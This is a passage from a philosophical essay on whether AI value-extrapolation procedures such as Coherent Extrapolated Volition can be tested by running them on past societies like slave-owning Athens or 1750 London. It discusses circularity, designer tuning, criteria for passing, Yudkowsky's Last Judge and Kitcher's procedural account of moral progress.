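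Even a variation of 2 per cent could be serious if only a narrow range of futures is good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, starts from the claim that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the value people could achieve, unless they make serious, coordinated efforts to reach the best outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not conclude that a great future is very unlikely, because people might reach one if they agreed on what to aim for. They compare this to building aircraft, which engineers managed because they were trying to, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine.

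The agreement would have to meet a high standard. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, describe it as "widespread, accurate, and motivational", meaning that future decision-makers would avoid all major moral mistakes, want to promote good outcomes and be able to do so. They think that people with diverse starting points are unlikely to converge on specific enough values if there are no moral truths independent of people's attitudes. If there are such truths, the correct view may be too alien to motivate anyone. They find it more plausible that people will partly converge and then trade, although threats and extortion could undo the gains. Every society might reject slavery on reflection and still miss a near-best future, so these doubts count more against strong convergence than weak convergence.

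### A proposal to do without convergence

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, would stop relying on convergence altogether. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they reject the idea that a society has a deep, hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse, citing Yudkowsky's 2004 paper when they describe it. They think societies function despite "internal misalignment that cannot be argued away" because their members have ways of resolving conflicts.

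In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) oppose an assumption they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational agents with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, will arrive at a single correct set of beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which a geometer can replace with another and still have a consistent geometry. They are not writing on behalf of their company.

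They accept that people everywhere learn some "thin" shared principles along with the "thick" ethics of their own culture, but argue that people cannot tell which of their convictions are thin and which are thick. Others may punish someone for breaking an arbitrary rule just as they would for breaking one that cooperation depends on. An Athenian might therefore be as sure that women should stay out of the assembly as he is that murder is wrong.

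As evidence, Leibo and colleagues point to research in which disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. This is a good reason not to expect ordinary debate to produce agreement, but it is weaker evidence about CEV, which would give people far more knowledge and time than any study's participants have had.

Their alternative to aligning AI with one set of human values is to ask "How can we live together?" and to rely on conventions and institutions that manage conflict. This might suit a society that already gives everyone a hearing. Athenian citizens settled disputes with one another through courts, an assembly and well-established customs, but they excluded slaves from the discussion. An AI that followed Athenian standards perfectly would have helped to catch runaway slaves. As Leibo and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, shared standards of appropriate behaviour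 can also stabilize bad behaviour.

### Using a procedure that fails in Athens

Someone who thinks the starting point matters can still favour CEV today. Yudkowsky's later definition applies CEV to currently existing humans, most of whom reject slavery. If they would still reject it after reflection, CEV can rule out slavery whatever the Athenians would have wanted. People today can rely on moral views they inherited without showing that they would have reached those views on their own.

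However, the extrapolated people would know how they came by their convictions, and this might unsettle them. Street emphasizes that people can step back from their values and ask what caused them. If a realist learns that she opposes slavery because of a historical accident, she has some reason to wonder whether the accident led her to the truth. A Humean has less to worry about, because she doesn't think there was an independent truth to miss. Learning why she opposes slavery need not give her a reason to stop.

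On this view, a procedure that fails the historical test may still be suitable for use today, since people may now hold a value that the Athenians lacked. But this defence covers only wrongs that people today have the values to reject. People today could have some equivalent of slavery that reflection would never lead them to give up. A realist would call that a failure of the procedure, while a Humean could say that they had made no mistake by their own standards.

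## The view that the test assumes the values it is meant to check

Some people think the historical test is circular. We already believe that slavery is wrong, we look for a procedure that leads to the same conclusion, and then we take that result as a reason to trust the procedure. An Athenian could apply a procedure to the values of modern Londoners and reject it if it did not lead them to accept slavery. His test would have the same form as ours and differ only in the answer it counts as correct. Our values can enter the test through the standard we use for judging procedures, the way we design them, or the facts and arguments we let them give the Athenians.

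### Distance from the present

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Whither Moral Progress?* raises the problem with the standard in an imaginary dialogue. One character, Obert, cites free speech, democracy and the end of slavery as signs that morality has improved. Subhan replies with the random-walk objection, that if people measure progress only by how close values are to their own, they will see progress even if values have wandered at random.

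The arithmetic supports Subhan. Suppose that a society's values are a point on a line, and that a coin toss each century moves the point one unit left or right. After n tosses, its typical (root mean square) distance from its starting point is √n. The typical distance between the present and a society n centuries ago is therefore also √n, which is 5 units for 25 centuries, 3 for nine, 2 for four and 1 for one. A historian who plotted these distances would see societies moving steadily closer to modern values, even though each move was equally likely to go in either direction.

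One reply is that we don't consider ourselves morally perfect. Yudkowsky could easily imagine a later civilization condemning us for how we treated chimpanzees, but he didn't think this showed that past changes were improvements. We may have misread the trend, like someone who sees that societies' values differ less from ours the closer they are to the present, and predicts that future values will differ from ours even less than our own do.

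Yudkowsky wanted evidence of a direction in how people revise their values, and an explanation of how they acquire ideals they did not have before. If progress means more democracy, for example, someone has to explain how people with no notion that democracy was good came to think so. He did not think it enough to name a direction, such as people helping each other more, and he quoted the computer scientist John McCarthy, who said that if everyone lived for others all the time, life would be like ants following each other in a circle. An idealization procedure might supply both the evidence and the explanation, but moving the Athenians' values closer to ours does not show that it has.

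### Could anything show that morals have improved?

Phil Goetz went further in *Value evolution*, a post criticizing CEV, and claimed that no observation could show that morals have improved. He argued that there can be evidence for improvement only if history could have gone in a way that counted against it. He challenged readers to describe a history that would lead a whole society to believe for a hundred years that its ancestors' values were better than its own, without changing its values. He thought this impossible because a society that judged other values better would already have adopted them.

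Readers pointed out that many societies have believed they were in decline. The Greeks described Ages of Man that began with a golden age, and Hindus have a similar doctrine of Four Yugas. Another reader replied on Goetz's behalf that these societies may have thought their ancestors came closer to meeting the same standards. For example, a Roman who called his contemporaries cowards would still value courage.

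Admiration for Sparta is a better counterexample to Goetz's claim that a society cannot rank other values above its own without adopting them. As one reader observed, people have admired the Spartans for more than two thousand years and wished they valued courage and discipline as much as the Spartans did. They cannot change their values just by wishing, so they still care less about courage than they think they should. CEV's clause about "the people we wished we were" depends on people being able to rank other values above their own in this way.

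Another objection was that Goetz's argument would also rule out evidence that knowledge has improved. It is just as hard to imagine a society that keeps its own astronomy while thinking its ancestors' was more accurate, yet we have plenty of evidence that astronomy has advanced. The reader who made this objection thought Goetz had confused what people would conclude from different evidence with what they ought to conclude. He also imagined finding good evidence that our distant ancestors, with the same brains and in similar circumstances, were much kinder, happier and more prosperous than we are. We would then have some reason to think their values were better, even if we didn't know what they were.

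These replies refute the claim that no evidence is possible, but they don't make moral evidence as independent as the evidence in astronomy, where people's beliefs don't affect whether an eclipse comes on the predicted day. Treating kindness and happiness as signs of good values requires a moral assumption. Most Athenians might have accepted that assumption, but they could have done so and still denied that the happiness of slaves counted for much.

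### Consistency and reversals

The discussion of *Whither Moral Progress?* produced two proposals for measuring moral change without first deciding that slavery is wrong. One was to ask whether people have fewer circular preferences than they used to. A man has circular preferences if he would rather be poor than enslaved, rather be enslaved than dead, and rather be dead than poor. The commenter who proposed this liked that it could reveal a flaw in his present ideals without determining which preference he should give up. It would also let him imagine someone persuading him of a moral view he does not yet hold.

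But consistency may not favour abolition. Goetz thought the virtues of the *Iliad* came close to reflective equilibrium, and that the Christian command to love one's enemies made Western ethics far less consistent. Several readers found his history crude, and one pointed out that nobody in the *Iliad* examines their views from a rival moral perspective, which reflective equilibrium normally requires. Still, a warrior code can be fully consistent, as can the coherent slaveholder's values. Judged by consistency, a society that gave up its doubts about slavery might count as having improved.

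The other proposal was to take moral judgments that have changed since some early date and count how often each reversed in that time. A directionless process should produce more reversals than a process with a direction, even if the directed process is noisy. The commenter recommended starting as early as possible, because recent changes may not have had time to reverse.

How much we can learn from the count depends on how quickly opinions change. Suppose a society has a 10 per cent chance each century of switching its view on a question, whichever view it holds. Over 24 centuries, it would switch 2.4 times on average. Among the questions on which it ended with a different view, it would have switched exactly once on only about 43 per cent, and at least three times on the rest. If we found ten such questions, all independent, and the society had switched only once on each, chance would be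 a poor explanation, since it would produce this result only about once in 5,000 cases. But if the chance of switching were 1 per cent a century, the society would have switched only once on about 99 per cent of the changed questions, and we could learn almost nothing from the count. Since people accepted slavery for thousands of years, the slower rate may be closer to the truth.

It is also hard to find ten independent questions, because societies copy one another and the same reformers often work for several causes. And it isn't obvious what to count. France abolished slavery in its colonies in the 1790s, restored it under Napoleon and abolished it again in 1848. The law changed three times, but French opinion may have changed much less.

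Another commenter suggested that moral change might be random except that people try not to return to a position they have rejected. Such change would involve few reversals but no progress. Goetz believed that people adopt moral reforms when the reforms become profitable to those in power, and these reforms would also rarely be reversed while they stayed profitable. A low count of reversals can therefore be evidence against the simplest random walk, but it can't show that values changed for the better.

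In the discussion of *Value evolution*, one reader proposed judging how values change instead of where they end up. He would accept a change that came from long thought but not one that an enemy had caused. Goetz replied that a person who wants his values to change must have conflicting values. Another reader answered that someone who wholeheartedly preferred to eat more fish would already be eating it, but he can consistently want to eat whatever good nutritional studies turn out to recommend. Similarly, an Athenian could approve of a way of revising his values without knowing where it would lead. This standard would not depend on modern values, but it also would not let us reject a procedure because it produced values that accept slavery.

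### Designing a procedure to give the answer

Suppose a designer's first procedure gives the Athenians more facts, and they still endorse slavery. She then adds a step in which they vividly imagine the lives of their slaves, and they endorse abolition. One can fairly ask whether she had any reason to add the step apart from the result.

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, put this challenge to theories on which a person's good, or his reasons for action, depend on what he would want under better conditions. He compared idealizing someone's desires to charging the battery in a watch. Charging it makes sense because there is a correct time that the watch might fail to show. But if the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct, and there would be no need to charge it. Similarly, if people's desires determine what is valuable, it is unclear why anyone should correct those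 desires first.

A defender could answer that corrected desires give more plausible results. Enoch did not think this was enough, because many theories could give the same results and a theory needs something else in its favour. He accused the theorists of starting with people's actual desires, finding that these gave the wrong answers, and then adding idealization as a patch.

A moral realist can avoid the challenge by treating the procedure as an instrument for detecting moral facts, and the wrongness of slavery as a fact to check it against. But someone who thinks that people's desires determine what is valuable needs another reason to idealize. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues that if a thing is wrong for me just because I disapprove of it, then I can never be mistaken, moral progress is impossible, and reflection is a waste of time. This is a reason to idealize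 that doesn't appeal to a verdict about slavery or anything else, but it doesn't determine which idealization the designer should use.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gave a more specific answer. In his view, idealization is meant to give people an accurate understanding of their options, including what it would be like to live with them. Someone who wants a thing only because he has a false picture of it doesn't, in a sense, want the thing as it really is. Sobel compared this to finding out which ice cream a person likes best. A careful tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each and change the order in which she tastes them. The tester can have good reasons for these steps without knowing which flavour will win, and can even run the test double-blind. Sobel also doubted that anyone who wanted to rig the answer would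 choose full information, since it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's answer justifies some parts of CEV better than others. It gives a good reason to show a slave-owner what life is like in a silver mine and in a city without slaves, but no reason to make him more sympathetic once he understands both. It also doesn't obviously support the clause about "the people we wished we were". Sobel was defending an account of what is good for a person, and slavery may be good for the owner even though it is terrible for the slave. The historical test also differs from the ice cream test because everyone knows in advance which answer will count as a pass. To come close to Sobel's blind test, a designer would have to settle and justify every step before anyone ran the procedure on Athens.

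Yudkowsky's limit of about three attempts at an acceptable procedure is one defence against tuning. He calculated that three attempts give the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where a bit is the information needed to settle one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A free choice among n options provides log₂ n bits, so sixteen attempts would give 4. Yudkowsky thought programmers should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen designs, and should rethink their whole strategy after even one failure.

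An influence of 1.6 bits is tiny compared with everything CEV would have to decide about humanity's future, but it is too much to allow in the historical test, because whether Athens reaches abolition is a single yes-or-no question. If any of the three designs gives the answer the designer wants, she can pick that one.

Yudkowsky also listed things programmers might try if CEV failed, such as starting with an idealized human who had an initial push toward altruism, or with an imaginary civilization whose members were all in the "99% niceness bracket". Either change might turn a verdict for slavery into one for abolition, but only because the designer had decided what counts as altruistic or nice. In the same paper, he warned against extrapolating people's compassion while leaving out their hatred. He argued that the judgment that compassion is good and hatred is bad comes from human minds,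 so it should be part of what the AI extrapolates.

His advice to the imaginary al-Qaeda programmers included a stern warning not to check that humanity ended up following Islam. The same warning applies to a modern designer who tunes a procedure until the extrapolated Athenians give up slavery.

### Putting the answer into the facts

Even a designer who never adjusts the procedure can get the answer she wants by choosing what the Athenians are told. *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007) shows how easily this can happen, using an imaginary device that lets someone today speak to Archimedes. The device takes the method that led the caller to say something, applies it to the beliefs of Archimedes's time and delivers the result.

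Suppose a caller recommends votes for women to Archimedes. If she arrived at this by recalling what her own culture considers wise politics, Archimedes hears what his culture considers wise. That might be advice to install a virtuous tyrant such as Hiero II, under whom Syracuse had fifty years of peace and prosperity.

She might then try a careful philosophical argument that starts from premises a Greek would accept and ends with equality before the law. But her method is to construct an argument that would persuade a neutral listener of her own era's view, so Archimedes hears an equally careful argument for his era's view, that wealthy male landowners should have special privileges. Disguising her argument does not help, because the device responds to the fact that she knew the conclusion before she began.

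The first people who turned against slavery could not have done so by this method, because nobody looks for ways to persuade himself that slavery is wrong unless he already half believes it. Something else must have changed their minds, and the caller needs to transmit that. The post suggests genuine doubt. If she has seriously wondered whether the scientific method is the right way to investigate the world, Archimedes may hear equally serious doubts about deferring to authority, but if she only pretends to doubt, he will hear Socratic questions that lead him back to authority.

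An idealization procedure can go wrong in the same way as the philosophical argument. The designer might give an Athenian a slave's memoir, evidence that free workers can run a farm and a good refutation of the theory of natural slavery. A defender of slavery could instead give him the accounts of the silver mines, the memoir of a contented household tutor and a history of violent slave revolts. Everything in both selections may be true. If the Athenian ends up agreeing with whoever chose his reading, his agreement shows the effect of the reading list.

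A fair extrapolator would need to choose material by a rule that doesn't depend on which conclusion the material supports. The extrapolator could include any fact that would change the Athenian's mind in either direction, along with the best arguments on both sides, and present them in several orders. If the order changed his conclusion, the designer would have to report that instead of choosing the order she liked.

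The chronophone is stricter about facts than an extrapolator should be. It treats a fact like any other belief, so "the Earth circles the Sun" reaches Archimedes as "the Sun circles the Earth". CEV is supposed to add knowledge, so it should be able to include the fact that the Earth moves. One commenter wanted to send only discoveries that the Greeks lacked but had no bias against. This would leave out too much for the historical test, because slave-owners were probably most biased about the facts that mattered most, such as what their slaves were capable of.

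Facts about later opinion are harder to deal with. Almost every country eventually banned slavery, and an Athenian might find this very persuasive. But people who run CEV today can't give it the opinions people will hold in two thousand years. Giving the Athenians this help would make their task easier than ours, so success in Athens would be weaker evidence of how well the procedure would work now. It would be fair to tell the Athenians that a rich society could do without slaves, because an AI in 400 BC might have worked that out.

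### Whether to judge Athens at all

Some philosophers doubt there is much point in applying our standards to Athens. Bernard Williams defended what he called the relativism of distance, which distinguishes real confrontations between ways of life from notional ones. A confrontation is real if a group of people could adopt the other way of life in their actual circumstances without losing their grip on reality or deceiving themselves. Nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so our confrontation with them is only notional. In such cases, Williams thought, words like "right" and "wrong" are out of place. He asked what use there was in imagining oneself as "Kant at the court of King Arthur", disapproving of its injustices.

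Williams thought that we need not judge the Athenians' way of life at all, which is different from saying that slavery was right for them. If he is right, there may be no point in asking whether a procedure returns the right values for Athens.

Miranda Fricker, in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams’ Relativism of Distance*, argues that Williams drew the line between societies we can judge and those we can't in the wrong place. People today could not sincerely adopt the Victorian outlook, which would mean denying women the moral status that supports the right to vote and feeling ashamed of showing their ankles. By Williams's own test, the Victorians should be beyond judgment too, but he didn't want to exempt them. Western liberals could not really take on the outlook of a Yemeni village either, although Williams held that people can judge any culture that exists today. Fricker also sees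 no reason why we must be able to join a way of life to criticize it.

She would limit relativism to blame. If someone could not have seen that a practice was wrong using the ordinary moral thinking of his time, we shouldn't blame him for it, though we may be disappointed in him. The historical test can do without blame, since its purpose is to find out whether a procedure would have corrected the Athenians' values.

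This purpose also weakens Williams's objection to the test. We consider what a procedure would have done in Athens to help us choose one that could govern how people live from now on. That choice is practical, even if criticizing the Athenians may be pointless. Someone who still thinks Athens is too remote could use London in 1750 instead.

Realists reply to Williams that slavery was wrong in Athens whether or not the Athenians could see it. On this view, the standard in the historical test is true, and not merely ours. Some people in antiquity already knew it, most of us have since learned it, and it would still be true if we had reached it by chance.

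Wilson, in *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?*, calls this view Dogmatic Realism and raises several objections to it. Thoughtful people in the past, with the same basic emotions as ours, accepted slavery and had their own justifications for it, so we can fairly ask how we can be sure that we are right and they were wrong. Moral opinions have also changed in ways nobody foresaw, and ours may change again. Yet she doesn't accept that moral judgments only express a tribe's preferences, which would make disapproving of ancient slavery rather like regretting that women once had to wear whalebone corsets.

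Wilson concludes that ancient slavery must have been wrong, because otherwise we have learned nothing since then about whether slavery is morally acceptable, which seems plainly false to her. She includes the ancients in the "we" that learned this, in the same sense that "we" put a man on the moon even though residents of the London borough of Redbridge made no particular contribution. This argument will not persuade Subhan or Goetz, because they question whether the change was learning. But it shows how someone can condemn Athenian slavery without claiming that their own judgment is independent of history.

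Wilson also thinks that some differences between societies involve no learning. In some societies, families always look after elderly relatives, while in others many old people live in care homes. Both arrangements have advantages, and she doubts that humanity could discover that one is better. If she is right, a designer should test procedures on slavery but not on care for the elderly.

### Firm judgments as evidence

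Any test has to rely on something the tester believes. A teacher who marks an arithmetic paper uses her own knowledge of arithmetic, and this is circular only if she then cites the pupil's answers as proof that her arithmetic is correct. In the same way, we can use our conviction that slavery is wrong to check an idealization procedure, and then use the procedure to ask about prisons or the treatment of animals. But we can't trust the procedure because it condemns slavery and then cite that result as proof that slavery is wrong.

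The Athenian with his reversed test can use his own firm judgments in the same way. Our test gives him no reason to change his mind, because he rejects the judgment it starts from. It can still help people who already oppose slavery choose between procedures, as long as bad procedures are more likely to fail it than good ones. Tuning removes that difference, because if a designer keeps changing the procedure or the Athenians' reading until the extrapolated values no longer support slavery, a bad procedure will pass too.

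Failures are less open to this objection than successes. If a designer hopes the Athenians will reject slavery, gives them a fair selection of facts, and they still endorse it, her hopes cannot explain the result.

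## What could count as passing

Suppose an idealization procedure is applied to the values of Londoners in 1750. The resulting values support abolishing slavery and giving women the vote, but also banning meat and making everyone attend church. Whether the procedure has passed depends on the criterion. A tester could ask whether the result matches present values, whether it is closer to them than the original values were, whether the procedure gives the same result for other societies, or whether the Londoners would accept the result after hearing it explained. She could also ignore the result and ask only whether the procedure met the standards of good inquiry.

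### Matching present values

Under the simplest criterion, a procedure passes if it returns the values most people hold today. This works well for detecting gross failures. If a procedure gives the Londoners perfect information and returns values that favor a more efficient slave trade, a tester can reject it without settling any difficult ethical question.

An exact match with present values would be suspicious, though, because they probably contain errors. In *Future-proof ethics*, Karnofsky says that common-sense ethics has a terrible record. He quotes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who points out that almost everyone once thought a father had a duty to beat his wife and children. Yudkowsky guessed that if he wrote ten inalienable rights into an AI, he would get at least three wrong.

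Even if people today are rarely wrong about moral questions, a procedure that works is unlikely to agree with them about everything. Suppose that they have a 95 per cent chance of being right about each of twenty questions, independently. The chance that they are right about all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so a procedure that always found the right answer would disagree with them about at least one question nearly two times in three. If a procedure never disagrees with us, it may be reproducing our mistakes because the designer's own values got into it, or into the information given to the Londoners.

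The criterion gives the wrong result whenever the values of the tester's own period are mistaken. In 1920 many educated people in Britain and the United States supported eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by controlling who has children. A supporter who tested a procedure on the values of 1750 would have failed it if it led to abolition and votes for women but not to a sterilization programme.

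### Moving toward present values

The participant who first suggested the historical test asked only whether a partial extrapolation would approach modern values. Suppose fifty simulated years of reflection lead the Londoners to ban the slave trade but not slavery, and to let married women own property but not vote. This result doesn't match present values, but it seems right to count it in the procedure's favour. Britain itself banned the slave trade before slavery, and gave married women property rights before the vote.

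To say that values have moved closer, a tester needs a way to measure distance. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, distinguish formal measures from substantive ones. A formal measure might count how many beings people show moral concern for, or how much of life they treat as a matter of duty. A tester can use these measures without deciding which duties are correct, but a regime with strict rules about dress, diet and prayer would score well on the second.

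A substantive measure lists particular goals. The philosopher Dale Jamieson's index of moral progress includes abolishing war and slavery, reducing poverty and class privilege, extending liberty, empowering marginalized groups, and respecting animals and nature. Present societies fall short of several of these goals, so a tester who used the index would not mark the Londoners down for giving up meat. Jamieson admits that the index would be hard to defend against the charge of ethnocentrism.

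Whatever the measure, a procedure could pass merely by weakening people's convictions. If it left the Londoners with no opinion about slavery, they would be closer to abolitionism than they were when they approved of slavery. A sound procedure could also fail if the tester let it run long enough to correct errors that we still make, because its results would then move away from present values. A procedure that had started to malfunction would move away from them too, and the tester couldn't tell from the distance alone which had happened.

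### Agreement between societies

A tester who doesn't trust her own values can run the procedure on several societies and pass it if the results converge. This works best when the societies start with opposite views. Ancient Athenians accepted some sexual relationships between men and left unwanted newborns outdoors to die. Londoners of 1750 hanged men for sodomy and treated killing a newborn as murder. If a procedure led both groups to the same views on sex and infanticide, those views would be hard to explain as the local customs of either city.

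However, people can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the truth. The Forethought essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy for much of the nineteenth century. The United States government put the Church under intense pressure to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A procedure that modelled social pressure could produce agreement in the same way, and the agreed view would be the more powerful group's.

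A procedure could also pass by ignoring its input. If it returned the designer's favourite moral code for every society, the results would all agree. The tester therefore has to check that the procedure starts from each society's values and that she can follow the steps from those values to the result.

The length of the extrapolation also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot, in any direction, will still be close together, but this doesn't show that they will be close after a hundred miles. Two neighbouring societies might agree after a short extrapolation only because they have hardly begun to reflect.

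### Acceptance by the people of the past

Under another criterion, a procedure passes if the people it started from would accept the result once someone explained it to them. This criterion is attractive because the result is supposed to be what they would want. It also catches some serious malfunctions. If a procedure returned a London in which everyone lay drugged and contented in bed, most Londoners would object, and an honest explanation would probably not change their minds.

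But people can also reject a great improvement. Yudkowsky used his example of Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000 to ask whether the past should have a veto over the future. Some would be horrified that federal law forced every state to treat black people as persons, instead of letting the white people of each state vote on the question. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but so disgusted by interracial marriage that they would wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. If their approval were required, they could reject abolition because of what followed it.

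The Americans in this example see the future without hearing the reasons for it, so a defender of the criterion could say that they need a better explanation. It is hard to say how much explanation would be enough, but an afternoon of it probably wouldn't be. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask the reader to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC, and they doubt that an argument that would persuade someone after millions of years of reflection would also persuade them quickly. But if the explanation lasts fifty years and includes everything the procedure taught the extrapolated Americans, the people who accept the result will be much like the extrapolated ones, and their acceptance will add little to the procedure's result.

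A reader of *Future-proof ethics* asked what would compel a conservative Christian born hundreds of years ago to change his mind if he considered today's society very sinful. A procedure might change it by correcting his beliefs about God, but he would probably see this as losing his faith rather than as an explanation.

#### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered a limited version of this veto. Before anyone set the AI irrevocably in motion, a person called the Last Judge would look at the extrapolated outcome and approve it or stop it. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded. In Yudkowsky's later article, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the judge rejects the outcome, so that the programmers learn only that it failed.

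The judge must say yes or no to the whole result, based on whether he finds it tolerable, and can't suggest changes. If a London judge of 1750 could send the result back with corrections, he might keep abolition, remove votes for women, restore the Church of England and end up with values only slightly kinder than those of 1750. The rule prevents him from revising the result piece by piece, but he might reject abolition because he couldn't tolerate women in Parliament.

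A judge today would find the decision no easier. Yudkowsky thought that any good future would contain something that horrifies us, just as our time would horrify people of the eighteenth century. He imagined a future in which infants get whatever their undeveloped minds would want, and so never grow into ordinary human beings. A judge shown this future sees weeping parents and reads wise philosophical arguments for the arrangement. Yudkowsky expected that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would get some wrong.

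If the judge is likely to be horrified even when everything has gone well, his horror isn't enough reason to stop. He can still recognize an outcome that nobody could want, such as a world without people, so he is more useful for catching malfunctions than for settling moral questions. Yudkowsky later proposed using the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the outcome for all of humanity. This would reduce the problem of culture shock, but a fault in the method of extrapolation may affect both the outcome and the judgment of it.

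### Good inquiry, whatever it returns

A tester might ignore the result and judge the procedure by how it reached it. The procedure would pass if it used accurate information, considered the best arguments on every side, corrected for bias and listened to everyone affected. One reason to test this way is Musschenga and Meynen's remark that an architect who changes a design at random, and happens to improve it, has not made progress in designing. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, recommends judging the process as a way to recognize progress without assuming that the answer we prefer is correct.

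#### Advice for an enemy

Yudkowsky's example of imaginary al-Qaeda programmers shows how people who disagree about almost everything might agree on a process. To guard against their own unseen mistakes, the programmers ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. He would refuse to implement the Qur'an, but one programmer says that if they found truly general advice, they could persuade him to take it by pointing out that he would want them to follow it too.

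This rules out any advice that names the adviser's own conclusions. The programmers can tell him to extrapolate a version of himself who knows more and has thought longer. They would like him to extrapolate only Muslims, but they can't expect him to agree, so they tell him to include the whole world. They also want him to extrapolate far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam. He can accept this advice because he expects a different result from the one they expect.

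Yudkowsky later compared this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree that experiments should settle it. He noted that such agreement is easier before anyone has seen the answer. A slave trader and an abolitionist in 1750 might likewise agree on a fair hearing if each was sure of winning. The great advantage of judging the process is that no other criterion results in a test the slave trader could endorse. Judging the process also avoids penalizing a procedure for going beyond present values.

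The slave trader might well withdraw his agreement if the hearing were fully described to him. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that people are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret experiments in living (practical trials of a new way of life). She discusses Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery, where freed people contested the terms of free labour and helped shape what others understood by freedom. If she is right, a procedure run on London in 1750 should include the slaves in the Caribbean, and should simulate life after abolition instead of just simulating a debate about it.

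#### Kitcher's ideal conversation

The philosopher Philip Kitcher has developed a detailed account of this kind, which he calls democratic contractualism. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines it. Kitcher imagines an ideal conversation among everyone who might be affected. They all have the best available information, and they regard one another with sympathy and as equals. Someone complains about a situation, the others decide whether the complaint is urgent, and they propose and try out solutions until they find one that everyone would endorse. A change is progress if people would keep it through an endless series of such conversations.

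The theory handles the case of slavery well. Slaves in 1750 ran away and rebelled, so there were plenty of complaints. It is hard to imagine slaves, speaking as equals, endorsing a solution that kept slavery.

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* uses a distinction from Rawls to explain what such a theory claims. A perfect procedure always gives the right result, as judged by a standard separate from the procedure. For example, if the person who cuts a cake takes the last piece, she will cut equal pieces. An imperfect procedure, such as a criminal trial, also has a separate standard but sometimes fails to meet it. A pure procedure has no separate standard, and its result is right because people followed the rules, as with the winnings from a fair bet.

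The historical test assumes that an idealization procedure can produce a wrong answer, as a trial can. We believe that slavery is wrong, so we check whether the procedure leads to that conclusion. If idealization is instead like a fair bet, where any outcome is right as long as the rules were followed, no result can count against it. A tester could check only whether the rules were followed, and would have to accept slavery if that was the result.

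She would also need to know what the rules should be. Kitcher proposes to find them by studying clear examples of moral progress, including the abolitionist, feminist and gay rights movements. This is a sensible way to look for a method, but a designer who studied abolition to build her procedure can't learn much from testing whether the procedure endorses it.

The theory has more trouble when the victims of a practice accept it, which Kitcher calls false consciousness. Suppose every woman in London in 1750 believed politics was for men. Nobody would complain, and even sympathetic men might conclude that nothing was wrong, so women's rights would never come up in the conversation. Good information would help if the women's belief depended on a factual mistake, such as the idea that women can't understand politics, but they might simply value the traditional arrangement.

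Kitcher's solution is for societies to review such restrictions periodically, even when nobody objects. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* argues in reply that his theory gives no reason to do this. If moral problems begin with complaints, a society without complaints has no problem to solve. The women learned their views in a male-dominated society, but that doesn't show that they would reject those views in an ideal conversation. Kitcher can say that a society has no obligation to change when nobody complains, or he can appeal to a standard outside the procedure.

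This objection is more serious for a theory of what progress is than for someone designing an AI. The AI has plenty of time, so the designer can tell it to review every restriction on every group, whether or not anyone has complained. But the review might still leave women without the vote, and then the designer would have to decide whether she trusted the process more than her belief in equal rights.

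#### Can a good process have an evil result?

Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, argues that a good process is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. He is criticizing the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi's view that progress is a learning process through which people get better at solving problems. In January 1942, Nazi officials met at Wannsee to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Sauer points out that they too were applying what they had learned to something they considered a problem. Not every improvement involves such learning, either. Extending marriage to gay couples gave more people access to an existing arrangement.

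Kitcher's conditions would exclude the Wannsee Conference, mainly because Jews would have had to take part as equals. But equality is itself a moral requirement, and the result in the case of slavery depends mainly on it too. An Athenian could object that a conversation in which slaves speak as his equals has already assumed the answer. A process can still favour one side even if it is fairer than simply choosing the answer. Fuerstein, in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, suggests that the idea of progress may depend on certain liberal commitments, however much a theory tries to avoid them.

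Sauer prefers to ask which arrangement people choose after trying both, an idea he takes from John Stuart Mill. He says he knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. France is a counterexample, since it restored slavery under Napoleon, though many former slaves fought the French army rather than return to slavery. Planters and slaves had lived under both systems and preferred different ones, so Sauer's test needs a rule about whose preference counts. If everyone counts equally, the slaves' preference easily prevails, but the Athenian will object to that rule too.

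### Control cases

A procedure that starts from the values of 1750 could arrive at abolition just by predicting what people would come to believe. To detect this, a tester can use a past moral change that we now think was a mistake as a control case. The procedure should not arrive at that change.

Eugenics is a good example. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Indiana passed a compulsory sterilization law in 1907, about thirty other states followed, and doctors sterilized more than 60,000 people under these laws. Many supporters were scientists and social reformers who considered themselves progressive and well informed. A procedure that extended the trends of 1890, or gave extra weight to the opinions of educated people, could easily have returned eugenics.

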